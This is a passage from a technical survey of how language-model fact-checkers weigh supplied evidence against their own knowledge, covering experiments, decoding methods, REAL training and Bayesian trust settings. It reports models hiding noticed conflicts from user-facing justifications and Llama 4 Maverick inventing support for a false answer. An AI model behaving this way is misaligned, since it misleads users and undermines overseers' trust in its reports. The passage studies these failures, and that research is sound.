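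Xu also tested the question itself, and an auditor should do the same. A judge that answers yes to everything would appear to recognise every conflict, so Xu asked the question about claims with one-sided evidence that the judges had labelled correctly. The two judges answered yes for 8% and 12% of those claims. Xu also asked it about claims that a judge had itself labelled Conflicting, and decided in advance that the judge should answer yes for at least 70% of them. Two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Small 4, did so for only 56% and 54%, so Xu drew no conclusion about those two models.

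In a second experiment, the judge listed the evidence on each side and then gave its verdict in the same exchange. The table shows the number of one-sided verdicts on the 150 claims.

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | After listing the evidence | Of these, the judge's own list contained opposing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44 | 27 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 | 33 | 23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72 | 58 | 27 |
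| Mistral Small 4 | 32 | 37 | 13 |

In about two thirds of their remaining one-sided verdicts, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 had written down evidence for the other side and then ruled against it. The median number of opposing items was two. The table also shows that asking for a list raised the number of one-sided verdicts in some cases and lowered it in others, so an auditor should collect the quotation separately from the production verdict.

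Xu's results do not show that parametric knowledge caused these verdicts. Both sides of the conflict were in the evidence, so a judge may have rated one side as stronger, and the study did not compare the verdicts with the judges' closed-book answers. Nobody independently rechecked the Conflicting labels either, and a reader could reasonably defend Refuted for the face mask claim, since the exception is narrow. The study does show that a judge can read the evidence correctly and still give the wrong verdict, so an auditor can't attribute an error to overruling without also checking the closed-book verdict.

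The probabilities that a model assigns to each label were useless here. In a run with gpt-oss-120b, the label that the judge chose had a median probability of 1.000. Conflicting was not among the twenty most likely tokens for any of the 57 claims where the judge wrongly took a side. Xu's explanation is that the judge writes its reasoning before its label, so the label is already settled by the time the judge writes it.

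### What models disclose about a conflict

A verifier's written reasoning sometimes includes a statement that the evidence contradicts its own knowledge. In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) measured how often five models wrote such statements. They gave the models multiple-choice questions that every model could answer without help, along with a document arguing for a wrong answer. The models wrote a short justification for the user before answering. A judge model then checked the justification and the reasoning trace, which chat interfaces often hide, for any explicit mention of the conflict.

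Only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. The models differed in where they mentioned it:

- *GPT-5.4* flagged conflicts more often than any other model.
- *Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro* flagged them substantially more often in their reasoning than in the justification. They often noticed the conflict and then left it out of what the user would read.
- *Claude Sonnet 5* did the reverse, and flagged far more conflicts in the justification than in its reasoning.

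An auditor who read only Gemini's justifications or only Claude's reasoning would therefore miss many of the conflicts that the model had noticed.

Every model was much more likely to keep its correct answer when its justification mentioned the conflict. Luo and colleagues call the most common failure *silent adoption*, in which the model accepts the document's answer without mentioning any conflict. They conclude that the model never noticed one, but it could have noticed without saying so. In *flagged adoption*, which was most visible in Gemini and Qwen, the model mentions the conflict and still gives the document's answer. For a checker that gives verdicts on the text, flagged adoption is the right behaviour, as long as the warning reaches the user.

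In a second experiment, users asked for help with realistic tasks, such as updating an emergency department's protocol from a document that recommended the wrong procedure for a stab wound. The models flagged nearly all of the documents they rated least plausible, but only about a quarter of those they rated most plausible. They also occasionally reported a conflict when the document was correct.

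If a verifier notes in its reasoning that the passage contradicts its own knowledge, and its verdict then matches its closed-book verdict, it most likely overruled the passage rather than misread it. GPT-4o did this when it rejected Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy. If the reasoning mentions no conflict, the auditor still needs the other records to tell the two errors apart.

### How far the reasoning explains the verdict

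Even a detailed explanation from a model may not give the reason for its verdict. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, studied cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two prompts. Both prompts included the same false answer. One presented it as a new source after the model's own answer, and the other told the model to rely on its own knowledge.

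There were 71 such pairs across eight models. The study removed phrases such as "the document says" and scored the similarity of the reasoning in each pair using sentence embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning). The average score was 0.784 when the answers were opposite and 0.817 when they were the same. Reasoning about two unrelated questions scored 0.140.

One pair concerned the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer, with "politician" as the false answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 partly accepted the false answer once and rejected it once. Both times it wrote that Seki was an astronomer, that he co-discovered Comet Ikeya-Seki, and that he taught guitar. An auditor could not have predicted the verdict from these facts.

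The similarity scores make this problem look somewhat worse than it is. Two texts about the same person share most of their content, and one sentence that rejects the document barely changes the score. The study also has only 3 to 13 pairs per model, too few to conclude much about individual models. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed reliably with its answer.

The models' 1-to-5 ratings of their own confidence were slightly more useful. On obscure subjects, models with lower confidence were more likely to accept the false answer. Models were also more confident about facts they had known beforehand, but this accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Claude's ratings were unreliable in a different way, because it often accepted false answers with high confidence when told to use its own knowledge.

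Models also sometimes invented support for a false answer. When the document placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama 4 Maverick wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska, but there is no such village. Jeripity Venkata estimates that about 9% of Llama's responses that followed the document falsely claimed independent knowledge.

The model's reasoning is therefore most useful where an auditor can check it. The auditor can compare a quotation or restatement with the passage, but confirming the model's account of why it preferred one source requires a test that changes the evidence.

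### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity have looked there for signs of parametric knowledge. Deng and colleagues recorded which neurons were most active when a verifier used evidence and when it judged claims from general knowledge. For each task they kept the most active neurons, accounting for up to 90% of the total activity, and the two sets overlapped by 73.3%. They interpret the neurons active only without evidence as a trace of parametric knowledge, which may compete with the evidence.

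The overlap only weakly supports this. Both tasks involve reading a claim and returning a verdict, so many of the same neurons would be active even if the verifier used its evidence perfectly. The remaining neurons may differ because only one of the prompts contains a document. Deng and colleagues also did not test whether switching off any of these neurons changes a verdict.

Their second measurement followed the verifier's internal state during the deletion test. Let *h*₀ be the state just before the verifier answers with the full document, *h*ᵣ the state after *r* deletions, and *h*ₖ the state when it judges the claim with no document. They computed

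cos(*h*ᵣ − *h*₀, *h*ₖ − *h*₀)

which is 1 if the deletions move the state directly towards the no-document state and 0 if they move it in an unrelated direction. On SciFact, the average for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.427 to 0.456 as the deletions continued. It also rose on FEVER and Check-COVID. It stayed nearly flat for the same model after training to abstain when evidence is missing. On Climate-FEVER the two versions were hard to tell apart, which Deng and colleagues attribute to its evidence being isolated sentences instead of whole documents.

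Deng and colleagues conclude that the untrained model falls back on its parametric knowledge. But deleting sentences also makes the prompt more like one with no document, so the state could move in this direction without the model using its memory. Their SciFact results support this explanation, since nearly all of Llama's verdicts had changed to NEI by the fourth deletion, and verdicts from memory should have survived. A better test would compare the drift on claims whose verdict survived with the drift on those whose verdict changed to NEI.

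Experiments that alter the model's internal activity give stronger evidence. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) tested models that accept both text and images. Each model was given a false statement about a person, building or artwork, then asked a question that either named the subject or showed a picture of it. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave its memorised answer 2% of the time if the question named the building and 83% of the time if it showed a picture.

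To find out why, Paraselli and colleagues intervened in two parts of the models: attention, which carries information from earlier words to later ones, and the feed-forward layers, which add stored facts about a name. When they blocked attention from the name to the false statement, the models shifted towards the memorised answer. When they also restored the feed-forward layers' normal output, most of that shift disappeared. So the statement seems to work largely by suppressing the recall of stored facts. With a picture, the models take longer to identify the subject, and the suppression comes too late.

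Overruling in a verifier could be a similar failure of suppression, but nobody has shown this. The models studied answered short factual questions, and the false statement always came before the subject's name. Language models process text from left to right, so when a claim comes before its evidence, the model processes the claim without access to that evidence. If the same mechanism operates in verifiers, putting the claim last should reduce overruling. A developer can test this without access to the model's internals.

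Attention is divided into parts called heads. Paraselli and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jin and colleagues, who found that some heads retrieve memorised answers and others retrieve answers from the prompt. Removing some of these heads shifted which source the model tended to use, and researchers have since built methods that steer models towards either source. These experiments show that heads can influence an answer, but not that they caused a particular wrong verdict. To show that, an auditor would have to repeat the intervention on the claim in question, which is possible only with open models.

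## Making verdicts follow the evidence

Builders have three main ways to make a verifier base its verdicts on the text it is given. Rewriting the prompt requires almost no extra resources. Changing how the model turns its probabilities into words roughly doubles the computing time, and training requires labelled claims and a model whose weights the builder can change. All three can also make the verifier follow a false passage more closely.

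### Rewriting the prompt

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to GPT-4o's grading prompt, using their test in which a wrong answer replaces the judge's reference answer:

- *Direct instruction* warns the judge that the reference may differ from its own knowledge and orders it to grade by the reference alone.
- *Examples* adds sample gradings, some of which accept an answer because it matches a wrong reference.
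- *Step-by-step reasoning* asks for up to five bullet points of reasoning before the grade.
- *Self-consistency* collects several such reasoned grades and takes the majority.

The table shows the accuracy gap in points for random (R) and plausible (P) swaps.

| Prompt | NQ-Open R | SciQ R | PopQA R | FreshQA R | NQ-Open P | SciQ P | PopQA P | FreshQA P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 | 13.0 | 22.0 | 10.9 | 8.4 |
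| Direct instruction | 22.5 | 34.1 | 18.5 | 21.5 | 11.2 | 20.2 | 10.4 | 7.4 |
| Examples | 33.3 | 49.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 15.6 | 26.6 | 12.4 | 9.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 40.3 | 66.2 | 15.7 | 35.0 | 8.1 | 17.8 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Reasoning with self-consistency | 42.7 | 65.4 | 16.7 | 39.6 | 7.1 | 11.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Only the direct instruction narrowed the gap in all eight columns. It removed 30% to 40% of the gap for random swaps, but only 5% to 14% for plausible ones. A gap of 34.1 points remained on SciQ, so GPT-4o graded at most 65.9% of the pairs correctly when the reference was swapped.

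The sample gradings made little difference with random swaps but widened the gap with plausible swaps on all four datasets. The ones that accept an answer all use the same question, about the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup, which may be too little for the judge to generalise from.

Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap for every plausible swap but widened it for random swaps on three of the four datasets. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that reasoning makes the judge rely more on its own beliefs when the conflict is large. Reasoning lets a judge compare the answer with the reference more carefully, but it also gives the judge more room to recall what it knows. When the swapped reference is believable, the judge may recall little that contradicts it, so the comparison decides the grade. When the reference is absurd, the judge is likely to write that it is wrong and grade on that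 basis, as it did for the question about Mowgli's main enemy.

The PopQA results fit this explanation. Even random swaps are often believable in that dataset, and reasoning narrowed their gap too, from 27.1 points to 15.7. Taking the majority of several reasoned grades barely changed the results for random swaps. A majority vote can remove occasional errors, but it can't correct one that the judge makes nearly every time.

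Lee and colleagues did not combine step-by-step reasoning with the direct instruction telling the judge to set its own knowledge aside. The combination might keep the benefit on plausible swaps without the loss on random ones, so it would be worth trying first in a verifier that writes out its reasoning.

The trial covered only one judge and one task, grading answers to questions. GPT-5's gaps were small even with the ordinary prompt, so a newer model may need little help. It may be harder to make models follow the evidence when it consists of whole passages, since models in *Task Matters* lost accuracy on conflicting passages even when told to answer only from them.

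The direct instruction also requires the verifier to set aside knowledge that could help it detect a false passage, as Jeripity Venkata's document-only prompt did. This risk is easier to manage with a prompt than with the other remedies, because the builder can change it for each request.

### Changing how the model picks its words

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and a decoding method picks one. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes context-aware decoding, which calculates these probabilities with and without the evidence in the prompt, then amplifies the difference.

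For a verifier whose output is a single label, let *p*ₑ(*v*) be the probability of verdict *v* with the evidence and *p*₀(*v*) its probability without. The method starts from *p*ₑ(*v*) and multiplies it by the ratio of the two, raised to a power α:

score(*v*) = *p*ₑ(*v*) × (*p*ₑ(*v*) / *p*₀(*v*))^α = *p*ₑ(*v*)^(1+α) / *p*₀(*v*)^α

Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores turns them back into probabilities. The ratio is above 1 for a verdict the evidence made more likely and below 1 for one it made less likely. With α = 0 the method is ordinary decoding, and a larger α strengthens the adjustment. In practice, the program works with logits, the raw scores a model produces before converting them to probabilities. It multiplies the logit with evidence by 1 + α and subtracts α times the logit without evidence.

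Suppose a verifier wrongly believes that Queen formed in Liverpool. It checks the claim "Queen formed in Liverpool" against a passage that correctly gives London. Its probabilities, ignoring NEI for simplicity, might be these, with α = 1:

| Verdict | Without evidence | With evidence | Score | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55² / 0.90 = 0.336 | 0.14 |
| Refuted | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45² / 0.10 = 2.025 | 0.86 |

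Ordinary decoding would return Supported, because the passage weakened the model's belief in the claim without reversing it. Context-aware decoding returns Refuted because it gives weight to the change the passage caused, and the passage made Refuted 4.5 times as likely. In this example, any α above about 0.1 reverses the verdict.

The method suits overruling, where the evidence moves the probabilities but not far enough. It does nothing for a verifier that ignores its evidence completely, because the probabilities are then the same with and without the evidence, so every ratio is 1. If the verifier misreads the passage, the method amplifies the misreading.

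Shi and colleagues tested context-aware decoding on older models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, using Longpre and colleagues' altered passages. With α = 1, LLaMA-30B gave the passage's answer 37.7% of the time, up from 9.6%. The gain was much smaller for FLAN-T5, which was trained to follow instructions and so is closer to a modern verifier. Its 11-billion-parameter version rose from 73.0% to 77.1%. On the original passages, where nothing contradicted what the model knew, that version's score fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to FLAN-T5 having been trained on the same questions.

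These tests covered question answering, summaries and completing proverbs with unexpected endings. Using the method for verdicts raises some problems that they did not examine:

- *The prompt without evidence.* If this second run keeps the usual instruction to rely only on the evidence, the model should answer NEI. Dividing by a high NEI probability then pushes the final verdict away from NEI, which is the wrong direction for a verdict on the text. The run without evidence should ask for a verdict from general knowledge, as the closed-book test does.
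- *Written reasoning.* Both runs continue from the same text. If the verifier has already reasoned its way to Supported, both runs will predict that label, and the method has no difference left to exaggerate. The builder has to apply it while the model writes the reasoning, or ask for the label first.
- *Evidence that agrees with the belief.* Suppose the closed-book probabilities are 0.95 for Supported, 0.04 for Refuted and 0.01 for NEI. A long but supportive passage makes the verifier slightly less sure, and they become 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15. With α = 1, the adjusted probability of NEI is 0.75, so the method turns a correct verdict into a wrong one.

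### Adjusting the strength for each word

Later methods try to avoid this kind of overcorrection by varying α. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FIDES*, argue that the conflict between evidence and memory affects only a few words of an answer, such as a name or a date. A fixed α distorts the harmless words and may correct the important ones too little. Their method sets α separately for each token, using three signals:

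- *Opposition* measures how much the probabilities for the next token differ with and without the evidence.
- *Shift* measures how much the model's internal states differ between the two runs, averaged over its layers.
- *Noise* compares the prediction that the model's middle layer would make with the prediction of its final layer, in the run with evidence. A large difference suggests that the later layers changed the answer.

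Yu and colleagues combine them as follows:

α = max(0.1, 1.5 × (0.5 × Opposition + 0.3 × Shift + 0.2 × Noise))

They set the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from how widely each signal varies, so that no signal dominates because of its scale.

The next table compares four decoding methods on two open models. AdaCAD, from 2025, adapts α to the size of the difference between the two runs. The first two columns of results show how often the model's answer matched the passage when the passage had been edited to contradict the model's own knowledge, and the next two show how often it matched an unedited passage. The last column gives computing time per token relative to ordinary decoding.

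| Method | Llama-3-8B, edited | Qwen3-8B, edited | Llama-3-8B, unedited | Qwen3-8B, unedited | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 70.2% | 75.4% | 82.2% | 85.3% | 1 |
| Context-aware decoding | 81.6% | 82.4% | 79.4% | 83.1% | 1.8–1.9 |
| AdaCAD | 84.2% | 85.3% | 81.2% | 85.0% | 1.9–2.0 |
| FIDES | 88.2% | 89.6% | 91.3% | 93.5% | 2.0–2.1 |

Context-aware decoding helped on the edited passages but did some harm on the unedited ones. AdaCAD avoided most of that harm, and FIDES did best on both kinds of passage. Yu and colleagues also mixed irrelevant documents into the search results for PopQA questions. With half the documents irrelevant, accuracy fell by 5.7 points for FIDES, 12.8 for ordinary decoding and 14.1 for context-aware decoding.

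There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. Yu and colleagues ran context-aware decoding on the unedited passages with α = 1.5, while Shi and colleagues had used 0.5 or 1, so too strong a setting may explain some of its loss. FIDES also gained eight or nine points where evidence and memory agreed, which is odd because there was little to correct. In the PopQA test with no irrelevant documents added, Yu and colleagues describe FIDES as only on a par with ordinary decoding.

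One published figure does not fit the formula. For answer tokens, Yu and colleagues report an average Opposition of 0.58 and an average Shift of 0.08. Even with Noise at its maximum of 1, the formula then gives an average α of at most 0.77, but they report 0.84. This may be a small reporting error, but a builder should reproduce the results before relying on them.

FIDES may also have less of an advantage for a verifier. A bare verdict is only a token or two long, so it contains few words that need protecting from the adjustment. The method could still help by applying a weaker adjustment to claims on which the evidence and the model's belief agree. Yu and colleagues tested only questions with a single English document, not verdicts. Another recent successor, *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026), aims to prevent the "neutral regression" named in its title.

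All of these methods need the model's full probabilities at every step, and FIDES also needs its internal states, so they usually require running an open model.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES can faithfully follow evidence that is wrong or has been deliberately altered. Context-aware decoding carries the same risk. Suppose the claim is "Queen formed in London", the verifier correctly believes it, and the passage gives Liverpool. With the same probabilities as in the first table, the method again returns Refuted with probability 0.86, but this time the verdict is factually wrong. If the verifier had instead given Supported a probability of 0.99 before reading, the adjusted probability of Refuted would rise to 0.985. For given probabilities after reading, the more confident the initial belief, the further the method shifts the verdict away from it.

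### Training on missing evidence

The third remedy changes the model itself. REAL, the method that Deng and colleagues use to teach verifiers to abstain, makes two examples from every training claim:

1. The claim with the full document. The right output is the correct label and the numbers of the sentences that justify it.
2. The claim with the same document after removing those sentences. The right output is NEI, with no sentences cited.

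The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, adds the two together:

loss = −log P(label, sentences | claim, full document) − log P(NEI, none | claim, shortened document)

Suppose one verifier relies on memory and another on its evidence, and both give the right output for the full document a probability of 0.95. Each has a loss of 0.05 on the first term. For the shortened document, the verifier that relies on memory keeps its verdict and gives NEI a probability of only 0.05, which adds 3.00 to its loss. The other gives NEI a probability of 0.95, which adds 0.05. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the first term, so both verifiers would have the same loss.

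Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B only on FEVER claims and tested it on FEVER and three other datasets. The table compares the original model with two copies, one trained with ordinary fine-tuning and one with REAL. The ideal Immediate Sensitivity is 100.

| Claims | Version | Accuracy | After one deletion | Immediate Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Untrained | 83.1 | 46.7 | 43.79 |
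| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2 | 85.8 | 10.75 |
| | REAL | 95.7 | 0.9 | 99.06 |
| SciFact | Untrained | 82.7 | 43.2 | 47.72 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 90.0 | 81.2 | 9.77 |
| | REAL | 89.4 | 7.0 | 92.19 |
| Climate-FEVER | Untrained | 69.4 | 43.6 | 37.14 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.5 | 81.1 | 3.92 |
| | REAL | 74.9 | 3.3 | 95.58 |
| Check-COVID | Untrained | 83.1 | 45.9 | 44.72 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.9 | 79.8 | 9.24 |
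| | REAL | 88.9 | 6.5 | 92.64 |

REAL made the verifier far more sensitive to missing evidence, including on the three datasets not used in training. It had a similar effect on Qwen-2.5-7B, raising that model's sensitivity on FEVER from 59.95 to 99.04.

### What the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning shows

The gap between 99.06 and 10.75 overstates what REAL's paired examples contribute. The ordinary copy trained on no NEI examples, so it may have learned only to choose between the other two labels.

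Sensitivity fell from 43.79 in the untrained model to 10.75 after fine-tuning on FEVER. Fine-tuning probably added little to what the model knows about the world, so the drop must have another cause, and the obvious candidate is the absence of NEI from the training labels. The untrained model is therefore the fairer baseline for REAL, which gains about 55 points over it, compared with 88 over the fine-tuned model.

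A verifier that no longer abstains can still often be right without its evidence. The ordinary copy was right on 85.8% of FEVER claims after one deletion and almost the same share after four. The claim-only classifier in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* scored 79.1% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims, using little more than their wording. So most of the ordinary copy's accuracy could come from the wording of the claims, and the rest from memory and leftover evidence.

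To test how much the paired deletions matter, a builder could fine-tune another copy on the same claims and add NEI examples that pair a claim with a document about something else. If that copy also became very sensitive to deletion, REAL's main benefit would be restoring the missing label. I expect the paired examples to keep some advantage, because a model can learn to reject unrelated documents without learning to notice that one sentence is missing.

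Another weakness of REAL's high scores is that the training and the test both delete sentences, so the verifier could have learned to answer NEI when a document looks incomplete. The control that deletes uncited sentences would show whether it did.

REAL also does little to address cases where the model overrules the evidence. It trains more directly against ignoring evidence, by teaching the model to abstain when the evidence is missing, but no part of its training deliberately pairs a claim with evidence that contradicts what the model believes. Lee and colleagues suggest fine-tuning judges on examples where the right grade goes against the judge's own knowledge, but they did not try it. Developers could do the same for verifiers by adding reversed passages, like those Schuster and colleagues wrote, to the training data.

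### The cost in accuracy

Deng and colleagues write that REAL achieves its gains without reducing fact-checking performance, which is true compared with the untrained model. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, REAL raised accuracy by a point on Check-COVID but lowered it by about half a point on FEVER and SciFact, and from 84.45% to 74.86% on Climate-FEVER.

Some of that loss may be only apparent. The ordinary copy still scored 81.1% on Climate-FEVER without the sentences it had cited, so most of its correct verdicts did not depend on them. Climate-FEVER's isolated evidence sentences may not always be enough to settle a claim, in which case NEI would be a reasonable verdict on the text, although the benchmark counts it as an error. REAL may instead have made the verifier too cautious. Reading a sample of the claims on which the two copies disagree would be necessary to find out which explanation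 is right.

The training data also affects how well the verifier cites its evidence. When trained without the extra evidence sentences that language models had marked for REAL, the verifier was about as sensitive to deletion but worse at finding evidence. Strict accuracy, which requires the right label and at least one correct sentence, fell from 84.86% to 67.40% on SciFact. On Climate-FEVER it fell from 68.69% to 56.56%, even though label accuracy rose 2.5 points. Strict accuracy is therefore the better measure for comparing versions if users check the citations.

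Deng and colleagues did not test REAL on false passages, so their evaluation doesn't show whether the verifier would question a false sentence. REAL rewards the verifier for giving a verdict whenever its document contains the sentences needed to reach one. A false passage can supply such sentences, so the trained verifier may be easier to mislead than the untrained model. Because editing the prompt can't remove a habit learned in training, the builder should test the trained verifier on false passages before deploying it, especially if the same model will also judge whether claims are true.

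## Deciding when a verifier should distrust its evidence

Some verifiers have to judge whether a claim is true, even though the passages they retrieve may be false or out of date. A verifier that always follows its passages repeats their errors, and training it to obey the text pushes it to do so however bad the passages are. If it instead always keeps its closed-book verdict, it repeats its own errors. To judge the facts, it needs a rule that takes into account how reliable the passages and its own knowledge are.

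### Weighing a belief against a passage

Suppose a verifier believes that Queen formed in London and then reads a page that gives Liverpool. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true before the verifier reads anything. Let *r* be the probability that a passage is right when it supports or refutes a claim. A refuting passage can turn up in two ways:

- The claim is true and the passage is wrong, with probability *p*(1 − *r*).
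- The claim is false and the passage is right, with probability (1 − *p*)*r*.

By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the claim is true after all is the share of these cases in which the passage is wrong:

posterior = *p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*)

If a verifier checks 1,000 claims with *p* = 0.95 against passages with *r* = 0.9, 950 of the claims are true, and wrong passages refute 95 of them. Right passages refute 45 of the 50 false claims. So 95 of the 140 refuted claims are true, a posterior of about 0.68, and the verifier should keep its belief. With *p* = 0.8, wrong passages refute 80 true claims and right passages refute 180 false ones, so the posterior is about 0.31 and the verifier should accept the evidence.

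| Belief *p* | Passage right 70% of the time | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The two cases are equally likely when *p* = *r*, so the verifier should keep its belief only if that belief is more reliable than the passage. When the passage supports the claim, the same formula applies with *r* and 1 − *r* swapped.

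A verdict with a posterior of 0.68 may still be too uncertain to publish. If a right verdict scores one point, a wrong one loses *c* points, and abstaining scores zero, then giving a verdict beats abstaining only when its probability exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). This threshold is 0.5 when *c* = 1 and 0.8 when *c* = 4, so the verifier in the example should abstain when *c* = 4.

The formula assumes that passages are wrong equally often about true and false claims, and that their errors are unrelated to the verifier's. The second assumption fails if the verifier learned a falsehood in training from the same page that the search now returns. Agreement between the verifier and the page is then very weak evidence that the claim is true.

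Several passages count as several pieces of evidence only if they are independent. In the example, a second independent page that refutes the claim would lower the posterior from 0.68 to 0.19, but a copy of the first page would leave it at 0.68. According to *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), language models checking medical claims give too much weight to passages from the same clinical trial.

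### When the belief is overconfident

The rule fails if *p* is too high. Suppose the verifier reports 0.95 but is right on only 80% of the claims where it does so. The formula returns 0.68, so the verifier keeps its verdict. But the true probability is 0.31, so it will be wrong on 69% of these conflicts, compared with 31% if it followed the passage.

Asking the closed-book question several times does not solve this. Based on the shares that Sun and colleagues publish, unanimous closed-book verdicts were right 54% of the time for Phi-4, 65% for DeepSeek-v3, 72% for Gemini-2.5-flash and 89% for Qwen3-32B. None of their seven models reached 90%, so if passages are right nine times in ten, none of these models should overrule a passage just because its own closed-book verdict never changes.

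A builder therefore has to measure *p*. The builder groups the closed-book baseline's answers by label and confidence, then uses the share that was right in each group as *p*.

The builder can estimate *r* for each kind of source by having people check a sample of retrieved passages. A more direct method is to collect 100 claims on which the closed-book verdict and the passage disagree, and count how often the passage was right. This estimates the formula's result to within about ten percentage points, without needing *p* or *r*.

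### Trust in the passages as a setting

Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that a system should treat its trust in the supplied text as an explicit prior, a probability that the user can set. In their scoring, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs 1, and abstaining scores 0. Let π be the share of passages whose answer is right, which plays the part of *r*. They call a rule fixed if it does not use π. Its expected score is then a straight line:

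*S*(π) = π*S*(1) + (1 − π)*S*(0)

where *S*(1) is its score when every passage is right and *S*(0) its score when every passage is wrong.

For example, a rule that always follows the passage scores 2π − 1, which is 0.8 when 90% of passages are right and −0.4 when 30% are. A rule that always answers from memory, with 70% accuracy, scores 0.4 whatever the passages contain. The two rules score the same at π = 0.7, so a system that knows π can follow the passage above that point and answer from memory below it. It can do better still if it also knows how reliable its belief is on each question.

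The decoding method AdaCAD sets its weight according to the size of the disagreement between the model and the passage. Such an adjustment does not replace π, because the disagreement can be just as large when the passage is right as when the model is.

Pham and Tran tested this on GRACE, a set of questions about facts in Wikidata. Each question comes with database facts that are correct, incomplete, wrong, or a mix of correct and wrong. When the facts were wrong, AdaCAD's weight with Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.375 if the model knew the answer and 0.367 if it did not. In the 267 cases where the model knew the answer but the supplied facts were wrong, it answered incorrectly 19.9% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 47.9% with context-aware decoding and 69.7% with AdaCAD.

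Their own system collects evidence about the model separately:

1. The model writes short notes on what it knows about the supplied facts, in six runs. A note that appears in every run is more likely to be true.
2. A small trained network gives each note a probability of being true.
3. The model states what the supplied facts say, what it knows, and how the two relate.
4. A classifier gives each candidate answer a probability, on the assumption that 25% of contexts are right.
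5. The user supplies π, and the system adjusts the answers that came from the context. It answers if the best candidate is above 0.5 and abstains otherwise.

The adjustment multiplies the odds of a context answer by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old ones. Suppose the classifier gives a context answer a probability of 0.40, which is odds of 0.67. If the user sets π to 0.5, the prior odds rise from 1/3 to 1, so the answer's odds triple to 2 and its probability becomes 0.67. The probability would be 0.95 with π = 0.9 and 0.18 with π = 0.1.

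On GRACE, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen3.5-35B and 35.0 with Llama-3.1-8B, where the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The best other method scored 29.4 and 27.5, respectively. Pham and Tran also varied the share of contexts that were correct. With Qwen, the system led by about 26 points when the share was 10% or 25%, and by 21 points when it was 50%. The lead disappeared as the share approached 100%, where following the context is already the best policy.

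These tests used the true share for π, which a builder would have to estimate. On ClashEval's altered documents, the classifier gave an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18% of the time, so its calibration did not carry over from database facts to passages. With Llama, a method that ignored the document and often abstained beat it on these documents, −9.5 to −29.1. Consulting the model's own knowledge also does not help when the model knows little. On questions about housing law, which the model got wrong 60% of the time, the system with Qwen scored 2.0 and a plain prompt scored 11.4.

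### PAVE: scoring conflicts by the verifier's prior belief

Pham and Tran tested question answering. PAVE (Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation), the testbed that Sun and colleagues built, measures the same trade-off in claim checking. It first asks for repeated verdicts without evidence, using ten runs in the main results, and sorts the claims into four states:

| | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
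| Same verdict every time | Known-Knows | Known-Unknows |
| Verdict varies | Unknown-Knows | Unknown-Unknows |

The claims come from three fact-checking collections, and each has true evidence. GPT-4o wrote false versions of that evidence by swapping names and other details or by changing the meaning of the passage. Changes of meaning misled every model except Llama3-8B more often than swaps did.

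Sun and colleagues score each verifier with four measures:

- *Correction Rate* (CR) is the share of initially wrong verdicts that become right when the verifier reads true evidence.
- *Persistence Rate* (PR) is the share of initially right verdicts that stay right when it reads false evidence.
- *Margin* = CR − (1 − PR) = CR + PR − 1. It subtracts the rate at which false evidence misleads the verifier from the rate at which true evidence corrects it.
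- *Odds of Influence* is the odds that the verifier changes its verdict. For wrong verdicts it is CR/(1 − CR), and a high value is good. For right verdicts it is (1 − PR)/PR, and a low value is good.

DeepSeek-v3, for example, kept 71.70% of its stable, correct verdicts when it read false evidence and changed the other 28.30%. Its odds of influence were therefore 0.2830/0.7170 = 0.395, or about two verdicts changed for every five kept. Llama3-8B kept 29.95%, so its odds were 2.339.

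The published Margin adds one figure for stable verdicts to another for unstable ones. For DeepSeek-v3 these are 0.4075 + 0.7170 − 1 = 0.125 and 0.6699 + 0.4405 − 1 = 0.110, which total 0.235. The sum gives the two groups equal weight, although only 7% of DeepSeek-v3's verdicts were unstable. The last column of the next table instead shows one margin over all claims, calculated from the published rates.

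| Model | Right with no evidence | PR, stable verdicts | CR, stable verdicts | Published Margin | Margin over all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 64.2% | 71.7% | 40.8% | +0.235 | +0.14 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 60.0% | 56.3% | 43.7% | +0.085 | +0.07 |
| Phi-4 | 42.3% | 49.4% | 42.8% | −0.004 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.7% | 50.6% | 29.8% | −0.115 | −0.17 |
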